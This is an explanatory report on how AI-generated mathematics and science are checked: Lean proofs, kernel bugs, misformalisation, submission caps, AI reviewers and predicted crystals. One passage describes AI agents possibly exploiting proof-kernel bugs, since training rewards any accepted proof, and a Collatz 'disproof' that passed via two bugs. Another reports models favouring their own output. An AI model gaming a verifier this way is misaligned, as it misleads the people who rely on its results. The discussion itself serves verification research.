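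The volunteers checked the proof with several kernels in case one had a bug. Lean's own kernel replayed all 175,187 files without an error. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda, a kernel written separately in another programming language, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on. He also confirmed that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Three more kernels accepted the exported proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false theorem.

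The maintainers issued their certificate before the slowest runs had finished. On 22 November, Buzzard was still waiting for Comparator to finish its kernel checks on the main proof. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a much shorter proof of the same theorems, which they had written with Claude. Rubinstein ran Comparator on it in its strictest mode, and all six kernels had accepted it after five hours. Because the theorems were identical, any run still going on the original proof now mattered much less.

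### A human-written draft

On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on his own proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Vakil had planned to wait another year, and that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the manuscript for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found using various AI models. Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

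The draft is about a sixtieth of the length of Alpöge's written version and far easier to read. Yet the longer proof was certified within a day, while nobody can say when we will know whether the draft is correct. AI readers were very useful for finding possible gaps, and they probably saved Conrad and others a lot of time. But somebody still has to check each gap an AI reports, and the author may be able to repair it. A report that finds no gaps wouldn't prove that the argument is right.

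If Masullo's proof can be repaired, a formal version would be the obvious way to settle the matter. Somebody would first have to fill every gap, because Lean won't accept a step that is merely plausible to an expert.

### Statements that miss their target

Misformalisation is the hardest failure for a machine to catch, because the formal proof is valid. Buzzard gives the example of a short Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The real theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, so this mistake would soon be noticed. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, as with the trivial statement from kinetic theory that Lean accepted.

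The Riemann hypothesis takes three lines to state, while a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000. A company called Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Buzzard's Xena post, the definitions needed to state the classification take up about 5,600 lines in a library that AI wrote, and he has not met anyone who claims to have read them all carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, since wrong definitions would probably have made it impossible to prove. This is decent evidence, but weaker than any available for the Riemann hypothesis.

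Sometimes the theorem proved in Lean isn't the paper's main result. Buzzard found this in about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. One paper claims to settle a 1960 question in commutative algebra, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that Lean checked the main theorem, but anyone who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

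The written argument can also differ from the formal one, even if both reach the same conclusion. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. So Lean supports the theorem, but not the explanation that people will read. Alpöge's release avoided this problem because it had no written proof.

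Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully into Lean. They show that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. Because this result concerns every possible text, it is of little use for estimating how often a good AI system mistranslates an ordinary paper. To measure that, experts would have to compare a sample of papers with their formal versions.

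### Hidden assumptions and faulty kernels

A dishonest or careless author can make a false result look checked without exploiting a bug in the kernel. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small files that all compile. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, one appears to prove that 1 is prime, and the last correctly proves that 2 + 2 = 4.

Three of the tricks change the meaning of something in the statement. If a file redefines the plus sign, for example, "2 + 2 = 5" may be a true statement about a different operation. Every kernel accepts these tricks, and only a person who reads the definitions will notice them. Two others rely on an added axiom or a placeholder, which `#print axioms` reveals. The last uses a setting that bypasses the kernel, so rechecking the proof exposes it. Comparator catches altered definitions only if somebody first supplies a trustworthy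 copy of the statement, as Mathlib did for the Riemann hypothesis.

Real kernel bugs turned up in the summer of 2026. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean and nanoda both accepted the disproof, but it was wrong.

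de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. Leonardo de Moura created Lean. When the kernel simplified certain complicated definitions, it dropped any parameter that the definition didn't use, and never checked it. A proof could hide an invalid expression there and use it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers had a fix ready an hour after somebody isolated the bug on 28 July.

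The version of nanoda that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developer had already fixed. The disproof needed both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the public report about nanoda. Running a second kernel is therefore worthwhile, but only if both kernels are up to date.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a harsher lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He wrote that he knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He thinks Lean puts too much into its kernel, which leaves more room for bugs. De Moura's account two days later partly answers the first point. An OpenAI security model had since found other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. However, these mistakes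 came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that people had relied on. Lean's developers are now also working on simpler kernels.

A more thorough response was to prove a kernel correct. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he began experimenting with this on 30 July. His early approach justified every step in a separate logical system and was too slow to be practical. His later kernel, con-leche, which Claude wrote under his supervision, comes with a general proof that whatever it accepts makes sense in ordinary set theory. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

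Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so there is some circularity. But a bug in the official kernel would matter only if that proof happened to exploit it, which is much less likely than a bug existing. A fault in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could also cause a wrong verdict. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second version, con-ron, in a different programming language, Rust. The same fault is very unlikely to affect both versions.

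A proof assistant's display can be wrong even if its kernel is sound. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean cut up text. The bug allowed the security firm Trail of Bits to produce a tiny, nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that appeared with blue check marks beside it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, but the incident is a good reason to recheck an important proof outside the program that produced it.

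### How much trust is reasonable

In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* (January 2026), Quinn Dougherty and Max von Hippel argued that, contrary to a common assumption, AI-written work can be slop even if a proof assistant accepts it, because a valid proof may be about the wrong statement or an unrealistic model of a program. They are particularly concerned about plans to use formal proof as a low-effort way to keep AI systems honest.

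Their objection is strongest for software. In 2009 researchers in Australia published a formal proof that the code of seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof assumed that the hardware works and that the compiler translates the code correctly. A user who wants security needs those assumptions to hold and the specification to rule out the attacks that matter, and mathematics alone cannot establish either.

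Proofs in pure mathematics don't rely on a description of hardware that could be wrong, so the objection is mostly about misformalisation, where the formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem. For the Riemann hypothesis, a reader can check for this by reading a short statement and its definitions, which mathematicians wrote and reviewed before the proof existed. A mistake there, or a fault shared by so many kernels, is far less likely than a mistake in an ordinary long paper. Suspicion is more reasonable for the classification of finite simple groups until people have read the 5,600 lines of definitions.

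Another worry is that AI agents will look for bugs in the kernel because this is easier than proving a theorem. Breitner hasn't yet seen an agent do this without being asked. But agents have strong reasons to try if their training rewards any proof that Lean accepts. Several independent kernels therefore matter more for AI-written proofs than they did for human ones.

### What formal proof costs

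Formal proof used to be slow, specialist work. Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics* lists the four colour theorem in 2004 and a major theorem about finite groups in 2013 among the milestones, and reports very little reaction from other mathematicians. The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, showed why formal checking was worth the effort. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998, partly by computer. After years of work, a panel of referees would say only that they were 99% certain the proof was right. Hales then started a project to check it formally. He expected this to take about 20 person-years, and the project finished in 2014.

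The seL4 proof also took about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of program code, or about two lines per person per working day. Because proofs took so much work, only software whose failure would be disastrous was worth proving correct.

AI has cut these times drastically. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska found the densest packing of spheres in eight dimensions, and she and others soon extended the result to 24. A system from Math, Inc. finished a formal proof for dimension 8 in five days, building on work that mathematicians had already begun, and then finished one for dimension 24 in two weeks. People had expected a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. Dozens of Claude agents run by Anthropic worked together to prove 30,300 intermediate theorems in 11 days, and the final proof used 29,500 of them.

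| Formal proof | Reported effort | Lines of formal code |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 operating-system kernel (2009) | about 20 person-years | about 200,000 |
| Kepler conjecture (2014) | about 20 person-years, estimated in advance | – |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 (2026) | 5 days to finish | – |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 (2026) | 2 weeks | over 200,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (2026) | 11 days | 13 million |
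| Navier–Stokes blow-up (2026) | 17 hours, after 88 hours to find the proof; several million dollars for both | – |
| Proof search on Erdős problems (2026) | hundreds of dollars a problem | – |
| Riemann hypothesis (2026) | about six weeks from the first result on Alpöge's timeline to the last | about 17 million |

Person-years and machine-hours measure different things. OpenAI may have been running a huge number of processors during the seventeen hours. If its spending was steady over the 105 hours, the formal proof cost about a sixth of the total, which was several million dollars. That is much less than the discovery cost, but far more than most mathematics departments could pay. The sphere-packing times also leave out the human preparation, and those for seL4 and Kepler include the time spent building tools that later projects could reuse.

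Proof search on an Erdős problem costs hundreds of dollars, but most attempts fail, so each solution costs far more. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their agent on 353 formal statements, and it resolved nine. If each statement cost 300 dollars, the total would be about 106,000 dollars, or nearly 12,000 dollars for each one resolved, which is close to GPT-6 Astra's cost per solution in Epoch AI's test.

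Individuals can now afford to machine-check a proof that someone has already found. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how Mitchell Taylor, who works on differential equations, checks his own papers in Lean, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model. If this became normal, journals could ask authors to machine-check their proofs before submission. Referees would still have to compare the formal statements with those in the paper, but could spend the rest of their time on whether a result is new and interesting.

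Checking a finished formal proof is much cheaper still. If a server costs five dollars an hour, compiling the original Riemann proof for 21 hours costs about 100 dollars. The person who makes the claim does most of the work, and everyone else can check it with little expert labour. With curl, most of the work falls on the maintainers who have to check the claims they receive.

### Work that is left for people

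Reading a theorem's statement takes little work if the objects are familiar, but much more if the definitions are new. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the website's own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages overstated what the files proved. No kernel could have found these exaggerations, because they were in the English text.

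The same audit showed that formal proofs need maintenance. Two of the 26 files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and the list of axioms for eight theorems had changed although nobody had edited the theorems. Maintaining 17 million lines could be a serious burden. Within two days of the Riemann release, volunteers had found that some checkers supplied with a newer Lean couldn't read the older export.

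Shortening the proof therefore had practical value, but was hard for outsiders. More than a hundred volunteers joined a project to trim it. Removing everything the final theorems didn't use would have cut only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau's team instead rewrote the proof. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary computer. A longer edition, of about 300,000 lines, includes explanations for human readers. Most of the original 17 million lines were evidently unnecessary, so the length of an AI-written proof is a poor guide to how hard the theorem is.

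Other libraries are growing faster than anyone is trimming them. De Moura mentions a repository of more than 50 million lines for a single theorem and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. He warns that the current way of running external kernels won't work at that size. Lean's developers are working on more compact exports and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

Understanding the proof will take longest. When Alpöge released it, nobody could explain it from beginning to end, and he wrote that he hadn't mastered large parts of it himself. By 22 November, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements. It proves none of the thirteen outright and relies partly on the Lean code.

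There are some reasons for optimism. The volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds the tools it needs, and much of this is established mathematics that Lean's library didn't yet contain, most of which experts may already know. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an AI proof from the previous month that specialists did manage to understand. That proof established a weaker theorem, that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie.

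The mathematician Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people understood them. The result about the equations for a fluid without friction had a readable proof. The Navier–Stokes proof was readable but incomplete. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean, and people understood it least. They still had the most reason to believe it, because it was the only one of the three that a machine had fully checked within days.

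With the certificate, a mathematician whose theorem assumes the Riemann hypothesis can now drop that assumption without reading the proof. The certificate doesn't help someone who wants to extend the method to other L-functions, because they need to know why a chain of √X theta lifts works. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively, and he plans to write it up and give talks about it.

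## Paper submissions: caps, public lists and AI reviewers

Nobody had to referee the Riemann proof, because Lean had checked it. Most research papers still need an expert reader, because few mathematicians supply formal proofs and many other subjects have nothing a proof assistant can check. In 2026, arXiv and STOC changed their rules because the experts who read their submissions were running out of time. arXiv hosts papers that no journal has reviewed yet, and STOC is a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

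AI use in mathematics papers was growing quickly by then. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used a language model to search for disclosures of AI use in all 32,944 mathematics submissions to arXiv between 1 March and 20 August. The share disclosing that AI had contributed to the mathematics itself, for instance by constructing a proof, rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. These figures exclude undisclosed AI use.

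Between March and July, the number of papers with such contributions rose from 73 a month to 470, while the total rose from 5,265 to 6,464. The extra AI-assisted papers account for about a third of the growth if none of them would have existed without AI. Over the whole period, these papers contained 510 claims to have fully resolved a named open problem. Jin and colleagues took those claims from the authors' own descriptions and did not check the mathematics.

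### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Volunteer moderators look at each paper before arXiv posts it. They reject work that falls short of arXiv's standards of scholarly interest, but they don't referee papers. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, more than one for every five submissions.

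Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has capped each person at two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded it. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

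Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaints about thin, narrow papers, "salami" papers that split one study across several articles, and dense papers written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors submitted many poor papers and took up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers could wait days or weeks.

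arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was another record, and an increase of 1,789 papers, or 4.4%. The count is poor evidence of whether the cap worked.

Submissions had been growing by about 2.8% a month for two years, so that trend alone would have led to about 41,500. STOC may account for some of the rest. It required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before its 2 November deadline, and it received 1,665 papers. Authors had surely posted some of these earlier and would have posted many others anyway. Still, a new rule that pushes hundreds of papers into late October could hide the effect of a cap.

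The cap was also unlikely to reduce the total much, because few people write more than two papers a month. If 500 people had each been sending six, the cap would remove 2,000 papers, or 5% of September's total, and two months of ordinary growth would replace them. But if those papers gave moderators the most trouble, their work could fall by much more than 5%. The number of support tickets and the waiting time for an ordinary paper would therefore measure the cap's success better than the number of submissions.

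The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. This loophole seems fairly harmless, because somebody who generates papers alone would have to find accomplices to use it.

The cap burdens an honest author who works fast more than a careless one. Rejected submissions count towards the monthly limit of two (Avasthi 2026), so a moderator's mistake uses up half the author's allowance for that month. A careless author with twenty AI-written papers can't submit eighteen of them that month, but can easily replace them.

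arXiv had already tried other measures. In January it began to require new authors to find an established author to endorse them, where an academic email address had previously been enough. This is a real obstacle for anyone sending papers under invented names. It is also an obstacle for honest outsiders. Liam Price, whose work with ChatGPT on Erdős problem 1196 Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, describes, has no formal training in mathematics and hasn't been to university. Price had collaborators in the field, but another amateur with a correct proof might not.

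In May arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what an AI had written, 404 Media reported. Of all arXiv's measures, this one best separates careless authors from honest ones. Honest authors can avoid the penalty by reading their own papers and looking up the references, which they should do anyway. One invented reference may be enough proof, and a moderator can find it much faster than they can judge the paper's argument. However, the ban affects only authors who leave obvious traces, and better models leave fewer.

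### STOC's rules for 2027

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* raises a different concern, about authors who use AI to solve an important problem without understanding the solution or why anyone cared about the problem. Their papers may be correct, but a conference is also where people explain their work and answer questions about it.

STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Its programme committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. The public list has 1,665. If three committee members read each paper, each of the 99 members would have about 50 to read, up from 24. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two conferences in the same field, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

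The committee calls its new rules experiments. One way to judge them is to compare the burden each puts on careless authors and on honest ones.

| Rule | Careless author | Honest author |
|---|---|---|
| At most five papers per author | Has to drop any further papers | Usually no cost, but someone with many students may have to leave papers out |
| Reviewers see the authors' names | Risks a reputation, if there is one to lose | Loses some protection against bias |
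| Every submission is public | Anyone may find the mistakes | Rivals see the work, and outsiders can infer a rejection |
| A video of 20 to 30 minutes | Has to learn the paper well enough to present it | Perhaps half a day's work |
| Disclosure of substantial AI use | Can leave it out | A paragraph of writing |

The five-paper limit is probably the least effective measure. Someone who would once have submitted nothing can now submit five AI-written papers within it, while a professor who supervises ten students could reach it with ordinary work.

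Disclosure depends on honesty, and curl's reporters stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports. But STOC doesn't penalise AI use, so its authors have less reason to hide it. Public posting is also meant to let reviewers put a paper into an AI system without breaching confidentiality, although the STOC call for papers still requires the authors' consent.

The video requirement is the most promising of the rules, because presenting a paper takes much less effort for someone who understands it than for someone who doesn't. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare slides and organise the talk, but one of them must appear on screen and present it. If nobody uploads a video by the deadline, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn.

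Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would take about 700 hours in total, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. They will sometimes reject a correct and important result this way, for example when a good researcher is a bad speaker. The committee accepts that because it wants talks worth attending, and authors can ask the chair for an exception to any rule.

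A recording is still a weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an AI-written script. Live questions would be much harder to prepare for. Questioning an author for ten minutes per paper would take about 280 hours, or less than three hours for each committee member, not counting the work of scheduling 1,665 calls.

Nobody can yet tell whether the rules kept the number down. It exceeded the expected range, but it might have been higher without them. FOCS, STOC's sister conference, discussed similar changes at a meeting on 9 November. Its organisers are collecting opinions until January through the *FOCS community survey* by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio.

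### OpenAI's 372 results

On 6 October, five days after arXiv's submission cap took effect, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems to GitHub. Under the cap, one person would have needed thirty years to post them all on arXiv.

Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, computing time equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this costs between 100 and 1,000 dollars. A referee who spends a day and a half on a proof, as First Proof's did, works about four times as long as the model. But this comparison excludes the model's failures, which outnumbered the results by nearly ten to one.

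OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. Most of the remaining manuscripts had no Lean proof of their main result and still needed human readers.

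Mathematicians began with quick impressions. For *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the Proofs and Prompts blog invited anyone to send a short response, signed with their name but no university or job title. In the solutions to two very different problems, Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field. The solutions also drew on a paper he had written with Sabine Braun and on Hannah Alpert's extension of it.

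Such recognition is a valuable kind of triage, because a person who knows the technique can see much faster than someone who doesn't whether the model has used it properly. OpenAI also doesn't have to find the right readers, because they identify themselves. But these readers will read the results they find exciting first, so a dull paper with a serious mistake could remain unread for years.

Leech and colleagues sorted some of the most striking results more systematically, by how significant and original each one was, whether it had a formal proof, and whether it would lead to further work. One paper proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a big step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the theorem is nine lines and uses the zeta function from Lean's main library, so people could quickly be confident that the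 theorem was true.

Another paper is about whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Its proof is only 62 pages long, but it is harder to check because it relies on two other papers from the same release, and no one had confirmed either. If each of the three papers independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 73%. Checkers should therefore start with the papers that many others rely on, even if they are less interesting in themselves.

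How hard a result is to check also depends on its type. Of the 372, 78 are counterexamples, which a reader can often test directly without following how the model found them, though the unit-distance result is an exception.

OpenAI helped by consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, setting up a procedure for revising papers, and promising to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. The workshops may be more useful than the summaries because they pay people to read the papers.

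### From a model's proof to a readable paper

Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams did much of that reading for *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* before it appeared, also in October 2026. The paper refutes two assumptions that computer scientists had long used to argue that certain problems have no fast solution.

The first assumption concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the assumption was that no method could lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount. The new method has an exponent of 1.9992. The second assumption concerns finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

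The savings are tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 removes less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method is no slower in other respects. The result matters because every argument that relied on the two assumptions now needs a different justification.

An internal Anthropic model produced the proof. Vassilevska Williams said in a note on the write-up that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. Readers therefore start with an argument that two specialists have worked through and put their names to. This serves the field much better than a raw proof, but it needs two people with exactly the right knowledge, and several hundred results would need several hundred such collaborations.

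This way of working fits the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which Jin and colleagues summarise as a call for transparency and for keeping established norms of verification, attribution, openness and human responsibility. OpenAI's release only partly met these demands. It included many formal proofs and a procedure for corrections, but outsiders could not use the model that produced the proofs.

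Such worries are arguably misplaced. A theorem that Lean has checked is no less true if nobody takes responsibility for it, and requiring a human guarantor for every result would hold back correct mathematics. Avasthi makes a related argument against arXiv's cap. In her view, people who use AI and automated laboratories can now get from a question to a result in days, and this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. She objects that how much science enters the record each month now depends on volunteer moderators' time rather than on how much science is being done.

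The objection is right about the correctness of formal proofs, which don't need a guarantor. It is much weaker on attribution, because Lean can't detect whether a model's argument was taken from somebody's paper. It also does little to address understanding. "Ultimately, the goal of mathematics is to understand mathematical phenomena," the mathematician Jeremy Avigad told Castelvecchi. As for Avasthi's complaint, the cap did not create the shortage of moderators. Without the cap, honest authors would wait in a queue behind everyone else for the moderators' limited time.

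### How well AI reads a proof

If people can't read everything, AI could read it instead. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find mistakes in proofs. They had three leading models of the time solve 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions. Trained annotators, most with advanced degrees, then marked each of the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked support or followed from an earlier mistake.

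The marking took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, even though these were competition answers with official solutions to compare against. The annotators accepted 58% of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were completely correct.

Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to mark the same steps. If a checker passes a share p of right steps and catches a share c of wrong ones, two of the reported scores are

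balanced accuracy = (p + c) ÷ 2

balanced F1 = 2pc ÷ (p + c)

Together the two scores determine both shares, but not which one is for wrong steps. It is probably the lower one, because the weaker checkers mostly failed by passing nearly every step. This is less certain for the two best models, whose shares are closer together.

| Checker | Right steps passed | Wrong steps caught | Score for locating the first error |
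|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 rarely raised a false alarm, but only because it rarely objected to any proof. This kind of weakness had not shown up on easier tests. One specialised checker scored 78 on an older benchmark and 37 on this one.

These models are more than a year old, and current ones very likely do better. But competition problems are easier to check than research. In May 2026 Castelvecchi wrote that language models still missed many errors in mathematical papers and reported some that didn't exist.

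For its 2026 conference, STOC offered authors an optional AI review of their papers before the submission deadline. STOC promised in its terms that nobody would store the papers or use them to train a model. False alarms do fairly little harm at that stage, because an author can often dismiss a mistaken objection in minutes, whereas a referee might need hours. One commenter on Woodruff's guest post about the trial, *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, asked whether the organisers had tried the tool on the bogus solutions to the P versus NP problem that people send to computer scientists. That would be a good test of whether the tool accepts flawed proofs, an error that satisfied authors are unlikely to report.

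### Checkers with the same blind spots

Adding a second checker helps less when both make the same mistakes, and a small example shows how much less.

Suppose 1,000 papers arrive, of which 100 are right and 900 are wrong. A checker passes 90% of the right papers and 20% of the wrong ones, leaving 90 right and 180 wrong. Papers must then also pass a second checker with the same error rates. If the two checkers' mistakes are independent, the second passes 20% of the 180 wrong papers, leaving 36.

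Now suppose that 135 of the wrong papers contain a kind of error that neither checker can detect, so both always pass them. Each checker still passes 180 wrong papers in total, so it must pass 45 of the other 765, or about 6%. The second checker catches nearly all of the 45 that the first passes, but none of the 135. The table assumes that the checkers' mistakes about right papers are independent in both cases.

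| Checkers | Right papers passed | Wrong passed, independent | Share right | Wrong passed, shared blind spot | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 180 | 33% | 180 | 33% |
| 2 | 81 | 36 | 69% | 138 | 37% |
| 3 | 73 | 7 | 91% | 135 | 35% |

When the checkers share a blind spot, the third one makes the result worse. The first two have already caught nearly all the errors it can see, but it still rejects some good papers. Each checker's error rate is the same with or without a shared blind spot, so someone has to compare which papers the checkers get wrong to detect the problem.

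A writer and a checker are most likely to miss the same errors when they are the same model. Price and Kevin Barreto routinely gave ChatGPT's proofs back to it and had it try again until it found no more errors, and many mathematicians now check their own text in a similar way. Aletheia's built-in verifier is a more elaborate version of the same idea, and it passed 137 wrong answers to Erdős problems.

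Repeating the cycle also raises the chance that a wrong proof passes. If the checker passes 20% of wrong proofs, and the model keeps replacing one wrong proof with another, the chance that one has passed after five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The final "no errors found" is therefore much weaker evidence than the same verdict on a first attempt. Barreto avoided this risk for problem 1196 by also obtaining a formal proof.

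A model may also favour its own work. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better work by people on tasks drawn from Epoch's research. If reviewers asked such a model to rank papers by people and by AI, it could rank good human papers too low even if it found every mathematical error.

The same problem arises when authors and reviewers use the same tools, as STOC now permits. Suppose 100 papers contain a serious error and an AI system can detect 80 of them. If all the authors run it before submission and fix what it finds, the committee receives only 20 faulty papers, which saves a lot of reading. But a reviewer who runs the same system on those 20 will probably find few of the remaining errors. Reviewers would do better to use a different system, or to check for themselves the step that the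 paper treats most briefly, where First Proof's referees often found the gap.

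## Predicted materials: GNoME, A-Lab and MatterGen

Checking a predicted crystal requires mixing the ingredients, heating them and identifying the product. On 29 November 2023 Google DeepMind published a list of about 380,000 crystals that its AI tool GNoME predicted to be stable. The same day, a team in Berkeley reported that its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. In January 2025 Microsoft published MatterGen, a model that designs crystals with requested properties, along with one compound that chemists had made from its suggestions. Other chemists have disputed how much of this was new.

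### Energy and the convex hull

A predicted material consists of a chemical formula, a crystal structure and an energy. The structure is a small box of atoms, or unit cell, that repeats in every direction. Researchers usually calculate the energy with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how the electrons behave. They also train AI models to estimate the energy much faster.

An energy means little by itself. A crystal is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by switching to another structure or separating into a mixture of other substances. Plotting the lowest energy available at each composition gives a boundary, the convex hull. Crystals on the hull are stable, while a crystal above it could release energy by turning into something else. Its distance from the hull is

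energy above hull = energy of the crystal − lowest energy available at the same composition

Take two invented elements, A and B, with energies in meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, on a scale where both pure elements are at 0. They form one known compound, AB, at −400. A model proposes AB₃ at −250. The same four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two spare atoms of B, with an average energy of

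(2 × −400 + 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = −200

AB₃ is 50 below this, so it is stable and the hull moves down to include it. If its energy were −150, it would be 50 above the hull, even though its energy would still be lower than that of the pure elements.

Suppose the model also predicts AB₂ at −280. This is lower in energy than the known materials with the same atoms, AB and a spare atom of B, which average −267. But two units of AB₂ contain the same atoms as one AB and one AB₃, which average −300, so AB₂ is 20 above the new hull.

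GNoME's two headline figures differ because a structure's stability depends on which materials it is compared with. About 2.2 million of its structures were stable relative to the materials in existing databases, but only 381,000 were still on the convex hull, and so counted as stable, after they were also compared with one another.

The example also shows how accurate the predicted energies have to be. AB₂ was only 13 meV more stable than the known materials, and GNoME's final models had a typical error of 11 meV. The Materials Project's *Matbench Discovery*, a benchmark for such models, reports that even accurate models can produce many false positives, because most materials lie close to the hull.

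### What the calculation leaves out

The hull is only a rough guide to what people can make. Diamond, for instance, is above the hull because it has a higher energy than graphite, but it doesn't turn into graphite on any human timescale. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count of known materials in which about half were on the hull and 90% of the rest were within 67 meV per atom of it.

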